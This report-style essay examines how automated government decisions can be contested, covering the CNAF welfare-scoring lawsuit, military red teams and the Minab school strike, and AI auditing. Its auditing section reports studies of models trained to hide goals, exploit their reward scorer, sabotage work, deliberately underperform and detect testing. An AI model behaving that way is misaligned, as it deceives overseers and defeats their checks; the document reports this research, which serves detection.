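CNAF, the family branch of the French welfare system, pays benefits to 13.8 million households a month. Its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes a model that scores the risk of overpayment and helps staff choose some of the households to check. Other checks are random or prompted by inconsistencies between records.

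Fifteen organisations led by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, first asked CNAF to scrap the scoring. It did not reply, and French law treated its silence as a refusal, which gave them a decision to challenge without naming an affected family. In October 2024, they challenged it before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net objects in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that low income, unemployment and disability benefits raise the score. The claimants also argue that targeting single-parent families discriminates by sex, since most single parents are women.

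In October 2025, the French ombudsperson told the court that the algorithm was discriminatory. In December, the claimants submitted an internal CNAF study from the same year, which acknowledged discriminatory effects, according to La Quadrature du Net. Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026.

CNAF started using a new model that month and published its code on 15 January, having previously refused to release the code in use. This created a problem for the claimants, who had challenged a decision made under the 2018 version. La Quadrature du Net (2026) asked for that version on 28 January and had received no answer when it filed its next brief. The internal study covered both models, so the claimants still had some evidence about the old one. The court planned to close written arguments around the end of January, and the claimants expected a hearing in the spring. It is unclear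 whether the court has ruled since.

The lawsuit may already have influenced Cnaf. In November 2025, a working group of its ethics committee discussed the high risk of litigation over such models across Europe and noted that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid. But Cnaf presents the new model as part of a broader strategy based on ethics and trust, so we cannot tell how much the lawsuit contributed to the change.

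### How organisations learn enough to sue

An organisation can start a challenge to a published law with little inside information. The SyRI claimants never saw the risk model, but they could read the legislation, the parliamentary papers and the official notices announcing each project. During the lawsuit, the State had to explain the scoring and confirm where it had used SyRI.

Without a published law, organisations need other sources of information. France gives people a right to request official documents, and La Quadrature du Net used it to obtain older versions of the CNAF code before it sued. Parliamentary questions are another source. In one, a member asked a minister for the code and a full list of the variables, and the government's reply, published by the Assemblée nationale, described the algorithm's main features. French law required CNAF to tell people when an algorithm had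 contributed to a decision about them, and Forteza complained in another question, *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, that it was not doing so.

After an investigation by *Le Monde*, the politician Stéphane Troussel referred the algorithm to the ombudsperson, according to a question published by the Assemblée nationale.

People who have worked inside an agency can describe practices that its documents omit. In November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) sued over data sharing between French police and welfare agencies. A former benefits inspector had told the group that inspectors commonly phoned police contacts to ask what they had on file about someone, and completed the formal paperwork afterwards. During a home visit, inspectors might note the number plates of cars parked outside and ask the police who owned them, to find out whether a woman who claimed to live alone had a partner.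 That inference could be wrong, since a car could belong to a visiting brother, but an organisation that read only the official agreements would not know inspectors were making it.

A leak may be the only way for an organisation to learn that there is a secret vetting system to challenge. The *Big Brother Watch* case depended heavily on leaks by Edward Snowden, who faces criminal charges in the United States. Relying on leaks is therefore unreliable, because a court may examine a programme only if somebody is willing to risk prosecution.

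### What the suits catch

Lawsuits without a named victim are good for exposing rule errors, and can expose pattern errors if the claimants obtain data like CNAF's internal study. They also help people who never suspected an error.

Lawsuits by these organisations seldom correct one person's record. Suppose an organisation persuaded a court that the rules for the system used to vet the engineer were unlawful because they didn't require anyone to check whether a phone number had changed hands. Future applicants would benefit, but the decision to refuse her would stand unless someone reopened her file. The court could order the agency to recheck every past refusal that relied on old phone records, but this would correct only record errors, not context errors.

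Organisations can sometimes get a court to order practical repairs. The Conseil d'État's *Public services* describes a case in which several organisations challenged a faulty website that foreigners in France must use for official procedures. In May 2026 the court ordered the State to take several measures to guarantee normal access. The website was not an AI system, but its faults affected many people who might never have sued on their own.

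Winning does not guarantee that the government will comply. La Quadrature du Net and three other groups challenged a system that identifies people suspected of downloading pirated works, and in April 2026 the Conseil d'État required changes to it (Conseil d'État, *Protecting copyright from piracy*). In September, Rees (2026) reported in *Hadopi* that the prime minister had still not acted and that the four groups had gone back to court.

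### Who chooses the cases, and who makes policy

Nobody elects these organisations, and they may choose cases that suit their funders or their principles. A privacy group might want to abolish a scoring system, while a family on benefits might prefer to keep it if it also caught underpayments. A Dutch organisation must promote the interests it sues over, but this requirement only partly answers the objection. In the SyRI case, the court admitted Privacy First, which claims to act for all Dutch citizens, but rejected the council that represented benefit claimants because it had no legal personality. The French coalition seems more representative, since it includes associations of unemployed people, single mothers and people with disabilities, but none of them can consent to a strategy on behalf of everyone the system scores.

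If an organisation does not sue, perhaps nobody will. An organisation's choice of cases is most worrying if losing one prevents affected people from suing later, so courts could reduce the problem by allowing those people to bring their own claims after the organisation loses.

Critics also object that judges should not decide how a government fights fraud. The Hague court showed some restraint. It accepted the State's argument that fraud was serious enough to justify a system like SyRI. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* considers this finding favourable to the government and "somewhat disappointing". The court also declined to require proof in advance that SyRI worked.

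Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had supported the claimants in court. In a statement reproduced in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*, he noted that the SyRI law had passed parliament "almost unnoticed" after officials had tested earlier versions for nearly a decade. If so, the judges overruled a policy that parliament had not carefully debated, and their judgment gave politicians a reason to debate it properly. Parliament also remained free to legislate again, and in 2024 it passed a law, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI", allowing several partnerships of public bodies to pool and analyse personal data.

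## Assigned critics and red teams inside the deciding agency

A court that strikes down a system's rules can help future applicants, and the engineer in Nairobi can apply for her visa again. But nobody can undo a missile strike, so an objection is useful only if somebody makes it beforehand. The people at risk cannot object, because warning them would also warn the target. Some agencies therefore tell their own staff to argue against a proposed decision. The evidence on whether this works comes mostly from laboratory experiments with human groups and, more recently, AI models. The US military built such a programme for choosing targets, then cut most of it in 2025.

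### Four procedures

In the simplest procedure, an assigned critic must argue against the proposal, whatever they think of it. Before an official refuses the engineer's visa, a colleague would read her file and look for weak points in the case for refusal, for example by checking whether she was using that phone number when someone sent the messages. The critic doesn't have to propose an alternative.

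In dialectical inquiry, a separate team assumes the opposite, here that the engineer is harmless, and builds the best case for giving her the visa. The official then hears both cases. This takes more staff, but a team that has to explain every message is more likely to ask why they stopped last spring.

An agency can also give the same data to two teams without telling the second what the first concluded. An analyst who knows that a colleague has identified a building as a naval base may be inclined to see one too. If each team misses 20% of misidentified buildings and their mistakes are independent, only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) will be missed by both. But two teams that rely on the same outdated database will probably make the same mistake.

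Finally, the agency can require the decision-maker to answer each objection in writing before acting, and to cite the evidence that settles it. This requirement can be combined with any of the other procedures. Without it, a busy official can acknowledge an objection and proceed without addressing it.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled the results of earlier experiments on devil's advocates in a meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had improved group performance compared with unchallenged expert advice. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group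 Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-play could replace real disagreement. Spirituality & Health (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low amount. A fourth person, B, either agreed or argued for a high amount. Some participants believed B meant it, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The arguments were preprogrammed and identical, so only B's apparent sincerity differed. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

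*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. The study varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and whether that opinion matched the role. The sincere dissenter did better than all three versions of the devil's advocate. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

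These results are compatible with Schwenk's because the comparisons differ. An assigned critic seems better than no critic but worse than someone who really disagrees. An agency could therefore ask staff for their private opinions first and give the job to someone who already has doubts. But the experiments measured judgements and plans in short exercises, so we can't infer from them what share of mistaken targets a critic would catch.

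### AI debaters and AI critics

AI could make critics much cheaper. In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge, either a person or another model, chooses between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with human judges who held strong beliefs about Covid-19 and climate change. Those who heard two models argue were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate, depending on the topic, than those who talked to a single AI adviser.

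*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on reading comprehension questions. The two debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found more mixed results with AI judges. Debate beat a single adviser, but it clearly beat having no adviser only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

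A commander who approves a strike without reading all the intelligence is in a similar position to the judges in the reading experiments. But in those experiments, the story contained the answer. Two models debating the engineer's file could not quote her phone bill, because it isn't in the file.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested a language model as the critic in human groups that received recommendations from another AI system. When the critic challenged the AI's recommendations, there was some evidence that groups became better at judging when to rely on them, and the critic did not add much to their perceived workload. This is encouraging for agencies whose staff defer to a score. An AI critic has no career to protect and could examine every file, but everyone knows it is playing a role, so Nemeth's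 objection may apply to it too.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

In August 2021 an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Analysts had watched him load water containers into his car and mistaken them for explosives. According to ProPublica, the strike helped bring about a new Pentagon programme for protecting civilians.

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which followed a year later, says that misidentification often causes civilian harm and that confirmation bias is one reason misidentification happens. It told the military's main commands to use independent red teams when choosing targets. These teams were to explore alternatives from the perspective of adversaries and the "civilian environment", and could serve as a devil's advocate. The plan initially gave eight commands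 two red-team staff each, with an expected need for four. Separate teams, including civil engineers and urban planners, would study how strikes might affect civilians. Commands also had to set standards for how certain they must be of where a target is and what the site is used for.

However, under the plan's definition, a red team could not delay a strike or require the commander to answer its objections. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) also quotes a narrower definition from military doctrine, which refers to the perspective of "adversaries and others" without naming civilians.

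About 200 people eventually worked on the programme, ProPublica reports, and the Army reopened a school to train red teams. In February 2025, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed major cuts. By April 2026 the Secretary of Defense had not announced a decision, but much of the programme had stopped. The inspector general found that the Army had halted funding for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm, and that none of the plan's 11 objectives was complete by the September 2025 deadline. The policy chief rejected a recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law, arguing that the department already complied.

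The president had dismissed the previous Pentagon inspector general, and Just Security notes concerns about the political independence of the successor's office. If those concerns are justified, the office has little reason to exaggerate the department's failings, which makes its criticism more credible.

The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the programme's central office shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, a team of ten shrank to one, though ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. The central office was also developing an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise, but that figure doesn't show whether the assessments were right.

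Critics of the programme told ProPublica that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. No good measurement exists to settle the argument. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures to show whether the plan was working, but the Pentagon disagreed. We therefore cannot calculate how many mistakes the reviewers caught before the cuts.

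### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while at least 120 children died according to later American reports. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013, according to ProPublica.

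President Trump blamed Iran. An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that the military opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault.

Most of what we know about the cause also comes from unnamed officials, either directly or through news reports. They say the target data was out of date. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that intelligence officers are expected to check older data against newer imagery. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the target database. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the targeting software had displayed repeated warnings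 to recheck old intelligence, and that staff had ignored them for "expediency".

It is less clear whether AI contributed. The military was using Palantir's Maven system, which combines satellite images, radar and intercepted communications. Maven also suggested which unit could best strike a target and how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets.

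Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blamed human error. In September Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's review had cited overreliance on AI, along with old imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, repeats that report under a headline that overstates the evidence. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any role in the strike.

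The reports about outdated data seem fairly reliable, because several outlets agree and old maps showed the school. The evidence that an AI model picked or misidentified the school is weak. AI may still have contributed by producing targets faster than staff could check them, which would fit both the human errors and the complaint about overreliance.

The Pentagon's findings might resolve this, but they were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Lawmakers told CNN, in a story carried by Egypt Independent, that a general from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command kept it. An official quoted by KEYT attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from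 probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress wanted the results. In October, DeCamp (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that officials intended to wait until after the November elections.

### What a critic needs

The error at Minab was in a record that any parent at the school could have corrected. An assigned critic could have corrected it too, but only with access to evidence outside the target file, such as a public map or a recent satellite image. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a study of teams whose members each hold a different vital clue, notes that such teams often fail to share their clues. The analyst's note from 2019 seems to have been such a clue.

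Critics also need time. If checking a target takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks for one person. But a building does not move, so staff can check it before a war begins. Former members of the programme told ProPublica that they would have started months earlier to map civilian sites and update the list of places the military must not strike. They could have begun with the oldest records and with targets close to homes and schools. Early checks would help less with a moving car like the one in Kabul, where a delay may mean losing a real attacker.

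Independence from the commander matters because a critic who wants a promotion may not want to stop a popular operation. Wes Bryant, who led the central office's assessments of civilian harm, told ProPublica that every command's first reaction to an allegation was to deny killing civilians. He also described an admiral who welcomed the reviewers, ordered studies of past mistakes and changed procedures in response. Commanders therefore strongly influence whether criticism is used. One defence official told The Intercept that the current leadership would have sidelined even a fully staffed office. If so, restoring the lost posts would not be enough, and critics would also need a way to take unanswered objections to someone outside the chain of command.

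If CNN's sources are right, the software had already flagged the relevant problem at Minab, and no one was required to respond. The software could instead hold back a target until a named officer records the date of the newest image and what it shows. Officers in a hurry might enter the same sentence repeatedly, so someone would have to check a sample of their entries against the images.

A similar rule for visas would require the official to record when the engineer got her phone number, which would expose the error in her file. It would help less with a context error, because the agency's records would still not show that the man was her landlord.

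## Automated red-teaming and AI auditors

Automated red-teaming uses software, often another AI model, to generate test cases that expose a system's faults. The software can run a vetting system on thousands of files overnight, while an assigned critic can read only one file at a time. Most experiments on automated red-teaming involve modern AI models, but nearly all tested chatbots and AI assistants rather than systems that score travellers.

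Testing a system is different from contesting one of its decisions. A test could show that the vetting system mishandles reissued phone numbers, but the engineer in Nairobi would still have no visa until someone applied the finding to her file. A special advocate might get her refusal reversed without fixing the fault for the next applicant. Testing is easier to start because the tester needs only permission to run the system, not a client, notice or standing. To help people already refused, the agency would have to search its old files for cases affected by the same fault and reopen them.

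### How the testing loop works

The tester first chooses a fault to look for, such as blaming applicants for messages sent by their phone number's previous owner, then generates cases that might trigger it, runs the system on them and judges the outputs. A person checks the apparent faults by hand, because some will be the tester's own mistakes. The tester then tries cases similar to each confirmed fault to see how far it extends. If the system wrongly refused someone whose number changed hands last spring, the tester can try numbers that changed hands last week or five years ago, and phones that a whole family shares.

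Petri, a tool from Anthropic, automates much of this for chatbots. A researcher describes in ordinary language what to investigate, and Petri simulates a setting and holds conversations with the model. AI judges score each conversation and pick out the most worrying ones for a person to read. In a pilot, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 different starting instructions. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes a method that searches for categories of questions that reliably trigger a fault, which is a way to look for failures similar to one already found.

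In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write inputs that might make another misbehave. Newer testers are AI agents that can hold a long conversation with a model, form a theory about what is wrong with it and choose tools to check the theory. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) calls them investigator agents.

### Changing one detail at a time

A vetting system produces a score, not a conversation, so a simpler method works:

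1. Take a copy of a real file and record its score.
2. Change one detail and leave everything else alone.
3. Write down what the score ought to do. It should stay the same if the detail is irrelevant, and move if the detail matters.
4. Run the system again and flag the file if the score does something else.
5. Have a person read the flagged files.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) includes a test for shopping assistants in which the tester sends requests that differ only in one stated characteristic of the customer, then compares the recommendations.

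Suppose a tester copies 1,000 vetting files and respells one transliterated name in each, for example by changing Mohamed to Muhammad. Both spellings stand for the same Arabic name, so the tester flags any file whose score moves by 10 points or more. Suppose also that the system wrongly treats the respelling as an alias in 50 of the files. These numbers are invented.

| | Files | Flagged | Not flagged |
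|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Fault absent | 950 | 19 | 931 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 | 941 |

The test finds 40 of the 50 affected files, or 80%. It misses the other ten because the system mishandles a spelling of those names that the tester did not try. The 19 false alarms occur because the model's output varies a little between runs. The tester sees only the bottom row, so someone has to read all 59 flagged files to find the 40 real faults. Rescoring the original files unchanged would help estimate how many flags are false alarms. If about 20 in 1,000 scores move by 10 points anyway, roughly a third of the 59 flags are probably noise.

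False alarms matter more when the fault is rare. Let p be the share of files with the fault, d the share of those that the test flags, and f the share of the other files that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are real is then:

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

In the example, this is 0.04 / 0.059, or 68%. If the fault affected 5 files instead of 50, the same test would flag about 24 files, and only 4 of them (17%) would have the fault.

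The tester can also change a fact that should affect the score. Suppose 100 of the files score 70 or more, the cut-off for refusal, and contain suspicious messages linked to the applicant's phone number. The tester adds a record to each file showing that the messages date from before the applicant got the number. The score then falls below the cut-off in 70 files but not in the other 30. A person reads those 30 and finds that 12 contain other evidence strong enough to justify the high score. In the remaining 18, the correction should have brought the score below the cut-off.

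Those 18 files show a serious fault, because applicants like these could send in a phone bill and still be refused. But the 70 files that passed the test may be more useful to the engineer. In each of them, the refusal depended on who held the phone number, so the agency should check those numbers with the phone companies first. Her file would be among the 70. The test can't show which of the 70 applicants really have a new number, because the tester invented all the corrections.

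### Tests with planted faults

Researchers measure how much an AI auditor misses by training faults into models and checking whether the auditor finds them. In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of four human teams discovered the goal, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

Anthropic then set an AI investigator the same problem. It could chat with the model, search the training data and use tools for examining the model's internals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator succeeded in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. Anthropic had used the same model while developing the investigator, so the results may be somewhat inflated.

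Two other agents did better at narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a fault that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the fault from models without it. The other looked for any worrying behaviour and found 7 of 10 planted faults, but it produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to read.

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 faults. Some flatter the user, and others subtly favour Russia's interests. The researchers trained the models not to admit their faults. An AI investigator that could only chat with the target model identified the fault in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many texts for the target to continue. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one would probably find more.

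The investigator's success depended heavily on how the fault was planted. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model that picked up a fault by accident, so neither figure is a safe guide to how an auditor would do on a real vetting system.

One of the 14 faults resembles bias against a group. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An investigator limited to chatting with the model rarely found this fault, presumably because it had little reason to say it worked there. Another tool got the model to write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the fault in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models. An auditor of a vetting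 system similarly needs some hint about which groups to compare.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two models without this training, which made it possible to check for false alarms. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He judged all five correctly, although he saw some warning signs in the harmless models too.

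The automated agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these got lost when it summarised and averaged thousands of transcripts. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An agency that saw only a vetting system's average error rate could overlook the engineer in the same way. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

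*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small addition to a model that trains it to report its own faults, using hundreds of related models with known faults as examples. An investigator with this tool succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool tested. The method requires access to the model's internals, which few outside proxies would get.

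| Test | Models | Auditor's access | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigator | 1 | Chat, training data and internals | 13% of attempts, or 42% when pooled | Not measurable, since the only model had the fault |
| AuditBench | 56 | Chat, with or without another tool | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Wrong guesses carried no penalty |
| Introspection adapters | 56 | Chat and internals | 59% | High on models without the fault |
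| Sabotage test | 5, of which 3 had the fault | Simulated conversations and coding tasks | 1 of 3 by the agent alone, 3 of 3 with a person | 0 of 2 with a person |

The success rates are less impressive when false alarms are counted. An AuditBench investigator makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any of them is right. An agency given all ten guesses might spend weeks investigating the wrong ones. The introspection adapters often report faults that were in their training data but aren't in the model being examined. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0% of its answers reported that kind of fault, but so did 15.8% of its answers about models with other faults.

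Auditors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they then miss more real problems. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs that an AI agent has falsified something. The detector caught 56.8% of cases when set to flag 2% of innocent steps, but only 18.9% when set to flag 1%.

A planted fault may also be too weak to count. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, apparently from a smaller set than the 56 in the main results. Only seven showed their fault in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. An auditor who finds nothing in the other six has not necessarily done a bad job. This matters less for the main results, because all 56 models there showed their faults more strongly than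 the original model did.

The faults planted in these experiments were habits of behaviour, which are closest to rule errors and pattern errors. None was a wrong fact about a person. The results therefore give some idea of how often an AI auditor would notice that a vetting model treats Kenyans more harshly, but not of how often it would notice that someone's phone number is out of date.

### Automated tools, experts and ordinary users

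Automated tools and human testers seem to be good at different things. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared the two on the same challenges and found that automation did better on most of them, especially those that required systematic searching, while people sometimes did better on those that needed a creative idea. Even two automated testers can find different faults. On AuditBench, an investigator that could only chat identified a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. When the investigator could also read transcripts from Petri, it identified the concern for animals in 37 runs and the habit of agreeing in 41.

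The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested the same applications in three ways. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST ran a fixed set of prompts, asked red teamers to break the applications' rules, and asked ordinary users to carry out everyday tasks. NIST (2025) gives risk scores for three examples, where 10 is the worst:

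| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application got its worst score from a different method. An agency that used only the fixed prompts would have thought the travel planner almost faultless, and one that used only red teamers would have underestimated the trouble ordinary users had with the TV guide. The scores combine different questions for different testers, so the gaps between methods are only approximate. The scores also can't be used to rank the three applications.

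Park and colleagues asked 71 students, most of whom had never done any red-teaming, to find faults in an AI shopping assistant. Each student worked alone for 12 minutes and with AI tools for another 12. The tools suggested attacks, judged the answers and drafted reports. The students counted 11 of their 248 unaided attempts (4%) and 51 of their 310 aided attempts (16%) as successes.

The AI helped each student test more widely, but as a group the students had tried every kind of attack and looked for every type of failure without it. Some students also began to imitate its suggestions, and a professional who reviewed the system warned that generated prompts can "converge upon averages". A Kenyan tester who knows how local companies reissue phone numbers should therefore probably write some tests before looking at the AI's ideas.

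Neither NIST's scores nor the students' results show how many individual faults each kind of tester found that the others missed, a number the two-search estimate requires. An evaluator could get it by giving automated tools, experts and people from affected groups the same copy of a system and keeping a separate list of the faults each group found.

Professional red teams don't seem to involve affected people much. The 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) rarely drew on users' views, though some tried to imagine themselves as users. Leaving users out is a missed opportunity if, as *WeAudit* (2025) argues, they can often identify harmful behaviour that expert audits may miss. Eleven of the 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

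### Why a clean test result can mislead

The most important limit is that a tester cannot know what only the engineer knows. Software could generate many innocent explanations for her messages, including that the man was her landlord, but it could not determine which one was true. It could still identify which explanations would affect the score. If a new phone number or a landlord's name would often bring a score below 70, the agency could ask every applicant about both, and special advocates could ask their clients.

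Invented cases may also differ from real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how an AI customer service agent performed with AI-simulated customers and with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 31% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with the Americans.

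The simulation also matched some groups better than others. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 13.0 percentage points for white Americans who spoke standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American English. An agency that tested its system on simulated applicants might therefore get the least reliable results for people who are already more likely to have trouble with it.

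*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 AI simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. A simulated engineer might immediately mention a new phone number that a real engineer would not think to mention. Starting from real files reduces this problem but does not remove it. If a tester changes an applicant's nationality from Kenyan to Norwegian but leaves her school, family and employer in Nairobi, the new file may be too unusual for its score to mean much.

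A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In the sabotage experiment, one model's written reasoning included the question "Is this real or a test?" before it refused an improper request. Anthropic has since made Petri's scenarios more realistic and now measures how easily Petri's transcripts can be told apart from real use. A simple model that turns a few data fields into a score is unlikely to have this problem, but a language model that reads whole files might, which is another reason to start from real files.

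AI judges make mistakes, and people may not correct them. The judge in the shopping experiment reported a failure in 275 of the 310 aided attempts, although the students counted only 51 as successful. Yet the students kept the judge's description of the type of failure in 96% of the cases it flagged, and submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also complained that AI judges' scores fluctuate. Human judges also have difficulty. NIST's reviewers, deciding whether an application had broken its rules, answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide 111 times.

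Changing one detail in a vetting file and scoring it again avoids part of this problem, because software can compare the two scores without an AI judge. But someone still has to decide what the second score should have been. That is easy when only the spelling of a name changes, but much harder when the new file adds that a suspicious contact was the applicant's landlord.

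## Cases in which a proxy and affected people examined the same system

When a proxy and the affected people have examined the same real system, we can compare what each of them reported. This tests a proxy better than planted faults and simulated applicants, which only show how well it finds errors that somebody has already thought of. Five cases come close to allowing this comparison. Two concern the American no-fly list, one Section 702 searches, and two welfare benefits in Australia and the Netherlands. Humans or simple software made most of the decisions.

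### Ibrahim and the form filled in backwards

Rahinah Ibrahim is the nearest real counterpart to the engineer in Nairobi. She was a Malaysian architect studying for a doctorate at Stanford when an FBI agent nominated her for several watchlists in November 2004. The form told him to tick the lists she should *not* be on, and he ticked the ones he wanted her on. He had meant to alert visa officers and have her searched at airports, but he put her on the no-fly list instead. The findings in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) set out what followed:

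| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | Police arrest Ibrahim at San Francisco airport. Officials take her off the no-fly list and let her fly the next day, but revoke her visa later that month. |
| March 2005 | She cannot board a flight back to the United States, and files a complaint. |
| December 2005 | Officials take her off the list for extra airport searches but add her to lists used by Australia and Canada. |
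| January 2006 | She sues. |
| March 2006 | She gets a reply to her complaint, which does not say whether she is or was on any list. |
| September 2006 | Officials remove her from the central watchlist. |
| March to May 2007 | They put her back, then remove her again. |
| October 2009 | They put her back under a secret exception to the usual standard of suspicion. |
| September 2013 | The agent learns of his mistake when her lawyers question him under oath. |
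| January 2014 | The court orders the government to correct its records and tell her that she is not on the no-fly list. |

Internal reviewers did quite well on the narrow question of whether she was dangerous. They took her off the no-fly list within about a day of her arrest, and in 2006 they decided that she did not meet the standard for the central watchlist. But for almost nine years nobody worked out how she had got onto the no-fly list. The form contained a clue, since she was marked on it as too dangerous to fly but not as someone visa officers should be warned about.

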